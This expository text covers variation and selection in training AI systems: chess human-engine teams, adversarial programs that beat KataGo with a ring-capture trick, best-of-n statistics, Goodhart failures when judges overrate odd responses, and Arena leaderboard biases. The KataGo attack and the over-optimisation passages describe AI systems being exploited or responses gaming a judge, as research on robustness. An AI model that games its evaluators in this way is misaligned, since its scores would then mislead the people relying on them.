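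Game results can settle part of the dispute. Guid and Bratko cite related studies in which skill estimates from engine analysis could distinguish players in different Elo ranges. Elo ratings are based on game results, so they provide an outside check on the engine's judgement. A larger study used a strong engine to analyse over two million positions and predict results between champions. For example, Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, reports a prediction that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Vasily Smyslov by 57 to 43. Although nobody can check that prediction, the same method can be tested on champions who did play each other.

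### When people stopped improving the engine's moves

For some years, a person and an engine together played better than either did alone. Kasparov promoted this form of chess, and in 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The engines seem to have cancelled much of Kasparov's advantage, which came partly from calculation.

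In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They ran several programs at once and were good at deciding which to trust in a given position. Their contribution was mostly selecting among the moves the engines proposed.

Correcting the engine helps only while the person is right often enough. If a good correction gains as much as a bad one loses, a player who overrules the engine ten times and is right four times weakens the team. As engines improved, they made fewer mistakes, and those mistakes became harder to recognise. People also had less to add when the engine could see further in every line they might check.

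The record doesn't show when human help became useless. The early tournaments were not controlled experiments, and the teams differed in hardware as well as skill. In top-level correspondence chess, players may consult engines for days over one move, and nearly all games now end in draws, so the results no longer show much about what the human adds. In ordinary play against the clock, a person who overrules a current engine will very probably make its play worse.

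### Programs that beat KataGo

Go programs show the circular results that Elo scores cannot represent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs called adversaries to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did. The adversary instead played a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

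The first adversary beat KataGo 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. Once both players had passed, the game ended with some of the adversary's stones still in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally remove such stones as dead, but the rules KataGo was trained on gave it no points for that territory, so the adversary won in a position that most Go players would call lost for it.

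After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, they trained another adversary, which won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

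By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% winning rate would put it about 620 points above its opponent. But the adversary loses to amateurs, so an amateur would have to be rated even higher, above a program that beats professionals. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

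KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its training games, at first 0.08%, from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested networks with more of this training, along with two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new program with a transformer, the type of network that chatbots use, in case KataGo's older type caused the weakness. *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same experiments, adds a result for the December 2023 network with more search.

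| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
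| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows don't compare the defences fairly. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. None of the defences stopped every new attack, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that made the December 2023 network give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

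Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, though they do not rule out a more general problem with neural networks. A program that plays only copies of itself does not learn to correct mistakes that it never exploits. Both players can misjudge a ring of stones for millions of games without either one losing because of it. This limits the third condition, since the opponent improves with the player but has the same blind spots. People also have something to contribute again, at least in Go. Tseng and colleagues say that humans can easily teach novices to defend against the ring attack, so a person helping KataGo might save games that it would lose alone.

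A wider range of opponents might remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that training a defence against any one fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. Finding those attacks takes much more computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

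## Producing variants and counting what selection gains

As with Dawkins's biomorphs, selection can only choose among the variants it is given. If the candidate responses are nearly alike and none contains the right idea, no ranker can pick it. A developer therefore has to decide how to make the candidates differ, how many to make, and how much to trust the ranker.

### Ways to make variants differ

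The easiest way to produce variants is to draw several responses from one model. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. If three words have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, their probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2, and 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5.

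In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) advises sampling with enough randomness to get varied responses. A higher temperature increases variety but also makes mistakes more likely, and it doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

Changing the prompt needs no training either, and the developer can simply keep the prompt that wins. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, tested a less obvious change, which was to tell the model less about the task. Five language models proposed methods for 12 scientific tasks, such as forecasting neural activity and planning spacecraft trajectories, with 112 proposals per model and task. Another language model sorted the proposals into groups that expressed the same idea. The originality of a proposal was

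1 − log g / log 112,

where g is the size of its group, so an idea that came up once scores 1 and an idea that all 112 proposals share scores 0. Average originality was 0.955 with a shortened task description and 0.926 with the full one. The best 1% of proposals also did better when the researchers ran their code, scoring 0.571 against 0.524, but that difference is only about as large as its standard error. The shortened description applied only to the search for ideas. The model that turned each idea into code read the full one.

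Checkpoints take almost no extra compute, because developers save them during training anyway. Checkpoints tend to behave like their neighbours, so they add little variety unless they are far apart. Training copies of a model on different mixtures of data takes much more compute, but the result is easier to reuse. If the copy trained on more computer code ranks highest, the developer can put more code into the next training run.

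Models from separate families, built by different teams on different data, probably make the most varied mistakes. They are less useful for producing the next generation of variants, because developers can train their own model on a rival's winning answers but usually cannot build on the rival model itself. Developers can also combine sources of variants, as Meta did when it collected rankings for Llama 2 from two model variants at varying temperatures.

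### What choosing the best of n gains

The value of all this variety depends on the judge. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of true quality among candidate responses to one prompt, and let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. Call a response's quality Q, the average quality μ, and the judge's score S, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If scores and quality are jointly normal, then

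Q = μ + σ(rS + √(1 − r²) Z),

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. The judge chooses by S alone, so the Z of the chosen response is zero on average. Its S is the largest of n draws. The expected gain over a random choice is therefore

gain = r × e_n × σ,

where e_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this result and checked it in simulations with 20,000 trials per setting. The largest discrepancy was 0.011σ.

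The expected maximum is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. It grows slowly, and *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that it never exceeds √(2 ln n) for n candidates. A perfect judge choosing between two responses gains 0.56σ, while a judge with r = 0.5 choosing among four gains 0.51σ. The weaker judge would need about 31 candidates to match a perfect judge choosing among four.

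A correlation of 0.5 may sound respectable, but it means picking the better of two responses only 67% of the time. When two responses differ in score and in quality, those two differences are also jointly normal with correlation r, and the chance that they have the same sign is

½ + arcsin(r)/π.

With r = 0.5, the arcsine is π/6 and the judge is right two thirds of the time. The formula can also convert accuracy to correlation. A judge who is right 75% of the time has a correlation of about 0.71, and one who is right 55% of the time has one of 0.16.

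A weaker judge can still be the better choice if it can score more responses. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* uses the same formula to compare two judges. Suppose people with r = 0.7 have time to compare four responses per prompt, and an AI judge with r = 0.5 can score 16. Selection by the people gains 0.72σ, and selection by the AI judge gains 0.88σ. If the formula holds, this is an argument for handing over to the AI judge early.

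A wider spread of quality helps twice, because there is more to gain and the differences are easier to see. If the judge's error has a fixed standard deviation τ, the gain becomes

e_n × σ²/√(σ² + τ²).

*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) notes that the gain is nearly proportional to σ once σ is much larger than τ. When the two start out equal, doubling σ multiplies the gain by about 2.5. But widening the spread by adding bad responses may also lower the average. With r fixed at 0.5 and four candidates, a temperature that widens the spread by half adds about a quarter of the original σ to the gain, so it is worthwhile only if average quality falls by less than that.

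### The formula and real judges

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how easy it is to put the wrong r into the formula. Landesberg used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, with four candidate responses to each. Two responses came from the same Llama model, a third from that model with a different system prompt, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

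The judge captured 21% of what a perfect judge would gain, whereas the formula would predict nearly half from the correlation of 0.47 across all responses. Much of that correlation came from prompts whose responses were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.27, which is much closer to the actual result but still too high, perhaps because the scores were far from normally distributed. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave two thirds of the pairs a tie.

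When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, it recovered much of the loss. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%. Those pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad response. Direct comparison helped less consistently when the task was to pick one response from four.

A similar doubt applies to *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026), which trained a model to predict a scientific paper's citation count from its title, abstract and date. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations after five years, but some of that may reflect differences between fields. When the predictor guided a program that generates research ideas, a language model acting as judge preferred the results by only four to three.

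Reddy M and Karmakar also found the ordinary correlation unreliable outside their simulations. In one test with computer programs, a judge with r of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the quality that a perfect judge achieved from 4,096 candidates. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so they estimated the correlation from ranks and combined it with the actual distribution of quality. This predicted the performance of real language-model judges with a median error of about 4%.

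### How selection uses up variety

Suppose a developer picks the best of four responses to each prompt and trains the model until its new responses have the same distribution as those winners. Each new response is then equivalent to the best of four original responses, so the best of four new responses is equivalent to the best of 16 original ones. A third round is equivalent to choosing the best of 64.

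*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) gives a way to measure the narrowing. If response i wins with probability p_i, the effective number of candidates is 1/Σp_i². This number is 100 when 100 responses are equally likely to win, and 1 when one response always wins. The table starts from 100 equally likely responses with no tied scores. Its last column uses a standard measure of how far selection has moved the model, explained below.

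| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single choice | Total gain, perfect judge | Effective number of responses | Limit on divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 1.03σ | 44 | 0.64 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.77σ | 12 | 1.84 |
| 3 | best of 64 | 2.34σ | 3 | 3.17 |

The first round gains 1.03σ, the second 0.74σ and the third less than 0.6σ. Selection by a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality would narrow the set of responses just as fast without improving quality. Real training follows this calculation less exactly. A model may learn something general from the winners and write responses that it would almost never have written before, so repeated rounds can produce better responses than the best of the originals.

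To see whether variety is falling, a developer can sample many responses to the same fixed prompts in every round and count how many different ideas they contain. Counting distinct phrases is easier, but two differently worded answers may make the same point. A language model can group answers by idea, though it makes errors too. When researchers with PhD-level training checked 150 pairs for Xu and colleagues, they agreed with the model on 84% of the pairs it had grouped together and 73% of those it had separated. If the count of ideas falls sharply, the developer can raise the temperature, bring back an older variant, or keep several different winners instead of one.

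### How far best-of-n moves a model

The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the new distribution produces, it takes the logarithm of how much more likely the response is than it was before, and then averages. For best-of-n the standard expression is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. It follows from looking at the percentile u of the chosen response, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The largest of n random percentiles has density nu^(n−1), where a single draw has density 1. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u for the winner is −1/n.

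This expression is an upper limit on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers have often treated it as exact. If a model has two equally likely answers, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while the expression keeps growing with n. The limit is nearly exact for long answers that rarely repeat, but loose for questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Ties also limit the divergence. If 20 of 100 equally likely responses share the top score, the divergence cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61, however many candidates the developer draws.

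Beirami and colleagues also show that when a judge picks the best of n responses, its choice beats a fresh draw from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the judge's own scores. This is the probability that the best of n + 1 random draws is one of the n candidates. With four candidates the limit is 80%, which a judge that assigned scores at random would also reach. So a win rate measured by the same judge that selected the responses doesn't measure their quality.

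### When the highest scores are mistakes

The gain formula assumes that a judge's highest scores are as informative as its ordinary ones. A judge might score true quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 contains an oddity that earns it the top score regardless of quality. This judge would pick the better of two responses 99.9% of the time. Using it to select the best of 100 candidates would gain 2.27σ. With 1,000 candidates, an odd response would win more often than not, and the gain would fall to 1.19σ. With 4,000, the gain would almost disappear.

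*Whether or Where?* (2026) gives an identity that covers such cases without assuming normality. If q(u) is the average quality of responses at percentile u of the judge's scores, the expected quality of the best of n is

∫ q(u) nu^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The best of 16 candidates scores in the top 4% of all responses half the time, and the best of 1,000 scores in the top 0.07% half the time. A test on 500 ordinary responses would contain, on average, less than one from that top 0.07%.

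Heavy-tailed errors cause the same problem. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a huge one falls more slowly than any exponential, which makes one extreme error more likely than several moderate ones together. When a response gets an enormous score, the most likely reason is then an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such an error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, responses above a very high score are on average no better than responses in general. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the average quality of the selected responses keeps rising with the threshold, provided quality has no upper limit.

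They then simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 candidates. In most of the simulations, quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, so the correlation between score and quality was about 0.89. With normally distributed errors, the quality of the selected candidate rose throughout. They also tried three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions with two distributions of quality. In five of the six combinations, the selected candidate's quality peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never achieved a significant gain.

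It is uncertain how often this happens with real judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found mostly light tails, though the result for one was ambiguous on random text. They suspect that selection more often fails because the judge's errors are related to response quality. In their example, a judge scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones, so the highest scores go mainly to overrated middling responses.

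Reddy M and Karmakar found that selecting from more candidates can make results worse when the judge is too simple for its task. Their candidates were short programs, and the judge scored them by which instructions they contained, without running them. Choosing by running the programs raised the share of correct outputs from 8% with one candidate to 83% with 2,048. Choosing by the simple judge improved results up to about 512 candidates, but by 2,048 the share had fallen to 10%. In a larger set of programs, the results levelled off instead of falling. Nobody had designed these programs to fool the judge. The danger is greater in a loop, because training on the winners makes overrated responses more common. The next section describes experiments that measured this over-optimisation.

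Keeping the divergence small is not a reliable defence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a divergence close to zero, by giving a little more probability to extremely overrated responses. Best-of-n is safer in one respect, because it can make a response at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected top score then grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal tails and below 1 for heavy ones. This limits score inflation, but quality can still fall, as it did in the simulations.

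### Discarding the weakest half

A developer who doubts her judge can use it to discard the weakest candidates, then evaluate the rest with a better method. Xu and colleagues tested this with the scientific proposals. They trained a language model to score proposals, using 40,733 whose code they had already run. The training compared only the top 5% for each task with the others, because the aim was to keep the best proposals rather than to rank them all correctly.

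The judge then ranked 5,783 different proposals for the same tasks. Discarding the lower half kept 82% of the proposals in the top 5% by test results, whereas discarding half at random would keep 50%. It also kept 79% of the top 5% by creativity, a score that multiplies originality, test results and how hard it was to foresee that the idea would work. Language models that were only prompted to judge lost more of the best proposals, even when the prompt included four similar proposals with their results.

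If a judge's scores and response quality were jointly normal, a correlation of about 0.41 would be enough to keep 82% of the top 5%. But a judge with that correlation would pick the better of two responses only 63% of the time, and would gain only 0.72σ of a possible 1.77σ when choosing one winner from 16. Such a judge is therefore much better suited to a first cut than to the final choice.

The researchers also added the shortened descriptions and the discarding to SimpleTES, a program that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions. Each version made 160 proposals per round for ten rounds. The combination reached a higher final score than the original program on all five tasks, for example 0.679 against 0.629 in detecting anomalies and 0.918 against 0.906 in analysing gene expression. It also needed fewer tests to match the original's final score. On the gene task, the shortened descriptions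 mainly raised the final score, and the discarding mainly reduced the number of tests. That reduction doesn't count the tens of thousands of tests used to train the judge. The judge was also used only on familiar tasks, so it may do worse on new ones.

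## Collecting human rankings and picking a winner

People are most useful for deciding between good variants that are close in quality. These decisions also take the most comparisons, because small differences are hard to detect. Even after many comparisons, the best variant's results are usually due partly to luck.

### How many comparisons a decision takes

The simplest ranking task is to show a person one response from each of two variants and ask which is better. Suppose one variant would win a share p of such comparisons in the long run. Researchers commonly plan for a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, counting errors in both directions, and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of comparisons they need is roughly

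N = (1.96 + 0.84)²/(4d²) ≈ 1.96/d²,

where d is the distance between p and 50%. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 comparisons, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. The chess calculations used a stricter standard, which would require nearly 40% more.

Rankers' mistakes pull a variant's win rate towards 50%. If rankers recognise the better response with probability a, the win rate's distance from 50% shrinks from d to (2a − 1)d. For example, if a variant gives the better response to 55% of prompts but rankers are right 70% of the time, it will win 52% of comparisons.

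| Share of prompts on which the variant is better | Rankers always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,200 | 4,900 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 7,700 | 31,000 |

A developer can estimate rankers' accuracy, a, by having two people judge the same items and measuring the share g on which they agree. If each item has a right answer and the two people's mistakes are independent, then (2a − 1)² = 2g − 1, so 58% agreement corresponds to 70% accuracy. But rankers may also disagree because they want different things from an answer. In that case, neither is wrong, and the win rate depends on whom the developer recruited.

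Collecting three votes on each pair of responses makes the verdict on that pair more accurate, but it's an inefficient way to compare variants. If each vote is 70% accurate and the better variant's response is truly better in 55% of pairs, the developer would need about 6,500 votes on 2,150 pairs, compared with 4,900 votes at one per pair. The three votes provide overlapping information because they all depend on which prompt came up. Extra votes make sense when responses are expensive to produce, or when the developer needs dependable labels for individual items, as in a human reference set (human-labelled items set aside to check an AI judge).

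### What to ask the rankers

A ranker who puts four responses in order supplies results for six pairs after reading four texts, instead of the twelve they would read if they judged each pair separately. These results are less independent, however, because misreading one response can lead to errors in three pairs. Long responses are also hard to keep in mind together, so lists suit short responses better.

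Allowing ties usually helps when rankers would otherwise guess. Suppose they see no difference in a third of comparisons and favour the better variant in 55% of the rest. If they can declare ties, the developer needs about 1,170 comparisons to collect 780 decisive ones. If they have to choose and pick at random when unsure, the win rate falls to 53.3% and she needs about 1,760. Forcing a choice is better only if rankers still pick the better variant more than about 52% of the time when unsure, which is possible, since people may notice differences they can't explain.

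*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares voice assistants and allows two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". Each counts as half a win, but a developer who trains on the results should treat them differently, because bad responses aren't worth imitating.

Rankers can also report how strongly they prefer a response. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, recommend asking rankers how confident they are and giving confident votes more weight. Suppose half of all preferences are clear and half are slight, and the better variant wins 60% of the clear ones but 50% of the slight ones. Identifying the better variant takes 780 comparisons if every vote counts equally, but about 390 if only the clear ones count. The gain will be smaller if people use the scale differently, or if they are most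 confident about superficial features.

An overall verdict is enough to pick a winner, but it gives the developer little idea of what to fix. Separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone are more informative, but someone has to decide how much each one counts. Voice Showdown asks users for an overall verdict first, and in spoken conversations they then say whether the losing assistant misheard them, gave an insufficient answer or sounded worse. These reasons don't affect the ranking, but they showed that early in conversations assistants lost mainly because they misunderstood the audio, while after the tenth turn they lost more often because of what they said.

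### Who ranks and what they see

If experts are right 90% of the time and members of the public 70%, one expert comparison is worth about four public ones, so experts are better value if they cost less than four times as much per comparison. On an everyday request, though, the person who made it may be the best judge of whether the answer helped. About three quarters of Voice Showdown's prompts are casual chat or open questions. Public users also bring their own prompts, which may represent ordinary use better than any the developer could write.

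Rankers shouldn't know which variant wrote which response, because they may favour a name they trust. Hiding the name may not be enough. Voice Showdown's users could recognise their usual assistant by its voice, so Gosai and colleagues change its voice during comparisons. They also match the gender of the two voices and start both responses at the same time, so that neither benefits from loading faster.

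Position can affect votes too. In spoken comparisons the first response had a slight advantage, probably because users always heard it first. Giving each variant the first position in half of the comparisons cancels this advantage on average. Developers can also estimate the advantage and remove it from the scores by adding a term b to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first response wins) = 1/(1 + e^−(r − s + b)).

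### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known public ranking comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the user votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes together. In the version that Huang and colleagues describe, each win counts as two wins, and each tie counts as one win and one loss. Arena converts the results to a scale like Elo's.

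Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that new and leading models may appear more often than others, and that the calculation reweights votes to keep the scores unbiased. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard.

Arena also filters votes for people with abnormal voting patterns and for responses that reveal which model wrote them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a correction for each bias.

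On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard, an average of about 43,000 votes per model. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that Arena has over 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors across all its leaderboards. Even so, the top two text models were only seven points apart, equivalent to a 51% win rate for the leader. Confirming that lead from direct comparisons alone would take nearly 20,000 votes between the two.

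### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, tested how much Arena's ranking depends on a few votes. They estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores exactly. In a set of 57,477 votes, removing two changed the top model from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

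In the two votes, one of the GPT-4 previews unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry formula gives such upsets extra influence, so a loss with a predicted probability of only 5% lowers a score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent. The Decoder reports that Broderick, one of the researchers, suggests the users may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

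This was a worst-case test, and removing two random votes would almost never have the same effect. The same thing can happen in sports rankings, where removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team. The chatbot result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 models were too close to separate. A developer in this position can treat the variants as tied and choose the cheaper one, or keep both for the next round.

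The ranking from MT-Bench, an older comparison of six models, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the answers and the 80 questions were designed to separate models by skills such as mathematics and writing.

The experts are probably not the main reason, because changing the top model still took 1.67% of the votes when an AI judge replaced them, compared with 0.018% for AI-judged votes on Chatbot Arena. The questions may matter more, or the leading model may have been further ahead, since Huang and colleagues found that rankings are harder to change when the gaps between models are wider.

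Arena now has a leaderboard for expert-level prompts and reports that it distinguishes models more sharply. But only 5.5% of all prompts are expert-level, so random errors in the scores should be about four times as large. The gaps between models would also have to be about four times as large to be equally convincing.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants. Their scores will still differ by luck, and the highest will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, because the expected maximum of 27 standard normal variables is 2.0. This is the winner's curse. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the developer picks the one that probably benefited most from luck.

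An Elo score based on N votes has a standard error of about 347/√N points when the opponents are equally strong and there are no ties. With 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, so the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high.

If the variants do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. For example, if their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is 11, the top scorer of 27 will appear about 30 points better than the average variant, but only 13 or 14 of those points will be real. Choosing it is still sensible because it is probably better than a variant picked at random, but it would be a mistake to report the whole 30 points as its advantage.

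### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules let large companies benefit from the winner's curse. Companies could test several variants anonymously, see the scores, and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

To find out how common this was, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked anonymous models which company had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had 16 more on the image leaderboard. These counts are approximate, because models sometimes name the wrong company. The researchers also could not see the private scores, so they could not tell how much Meta gained.

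The study used a simulation to estimate what a company might gain by testing several variants. The simulation drew variants from a family with an average score of 1,200, generated votes, and recorded the highest score. The study reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. A second simulation showed that a company with a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one.

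Cohere then submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual, but a company allowed to choose would publish the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

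The researchers also criticized unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. To test whether this data helps, they trained three versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts scored by an AI judge. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly.

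Arena had also stopped showing 205 of 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking if the prompts change over time. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of the others. The same could happen in a generate-and-select loop if a developer changes the prompts between rounds and compares new variants' scores with those of dropped variants. She can avoid this by keeping a few old variants in every round and giving them the new prompts.

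### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena rejected much of the criticism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any company could test models privately, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models. It also objected that ArenaHard has no human votes, so the training experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

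The most important dispute was about the simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the study, pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. If one variant really is better, a leaderboard is supposed to find it, so only the part of the gain due to luck is an error. LMArena estimated that part at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, since the standard error formula gives about 14 points without ties and less with them.

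The error disappears as new votes arrive, as LMArena also argued, but this takes time if the old votes still count. An error of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 after another 3,000 and is still about two points after 12,000 new votes. Meanwhile, the company can advertise the inflated score. The estimate also doesn't address fairness, because a company that tests 50 variants has more chances to find one that Arena's users like than one that tests a single variant.

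Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena did neither, and its April 2026 rules still let companies test multiple variants, subject to capacity, and withdraw them before release. But since September 2025, a model tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" label after release until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, and removes a model from the leaderboard if the released version differs from the one tested.

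Arena has a commercial interest in its relations with these companies. It began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

### Testing the winner again

A developer can remove the winner's curse from her results by testing the winner again and ignoring the votes used to select it. Suppose she compares each of 27 variants with the current model 200 times, and none is actually better or worse than that model. By chance, the top variant will win about 57% of its comparisons, an apparent lead of roughly 50 Elo points. If she then runs 780 new comparisons between that variant and the current model, the expected result is 50%. The second test adds only 14% to the number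 of votes.

Requiring statistical significance in the first test isn't enough. With 27 variants and the usual 5% threshold, there is about an even chance that at least one useless variant will look significantly better than the current model. Fishtest uses a similar safeguard for chess programs by requiring a patch that passes the fast test to pass another test with new, slower games.

The second test should use new prompts and, if possible, new rankers. Otherwise a variant that happened to suit the first ones will benefit from the same luck again. The developer should also set the number of comparisons in advance or use a sequential test like Fishtest's. If the winner fails the second test, the developer shouldn't keep retesting it until it passes.

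A small first test can also miss a good variant. If one of the 27 would really win 55% of the time and the others 50%, then after 200 comparisons per variant it will come first only about three times in ten. It will be in the top five about two thirds of the time, so it may be worth retesting all five. Luck will again inflate the best score in the retest, by about two percentage points if all five are equally good and each gets 780 comparisons. A fair estimate of the winner's advantage therefore needs one more test of that variant alone.

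These precautions matter more when the loop repeats. A developer who adds up the winners' scores from ten such first tests could record a gain of 500 Elo points even if the model hasn't improved. Comparing the latest variant directly with the original model, on prompts not used in the selection, would reveal the mistake.

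## Training on the winners and repeating the round

Training a model to respond like the winners takes far more judgements than people can easily supply, so developers usually fit a reward model to the rankings and use it to choose among new responses. This AI judge is most accurate on responses like those people have already ranked, so people need to rank new ones as training makes the model's responses less similar to those.

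### Fitting a reward model

Meta built its reward models for Llama 2 from the chat model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). This was meant to give the reward models the same information as the chat model, because a reward model with less information might give high scores to invented facts.

For each ranked pair, training reduces the loss

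−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

where x is the prompt, w is the response the ranker preferred, l is the other response, r is the judge's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability of the ranker's choice, so a low loss means that the judge would have predicted it. If the judge gives both responses the same score, the loss is 0.69. It is 0.13 if the preferred response is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind.

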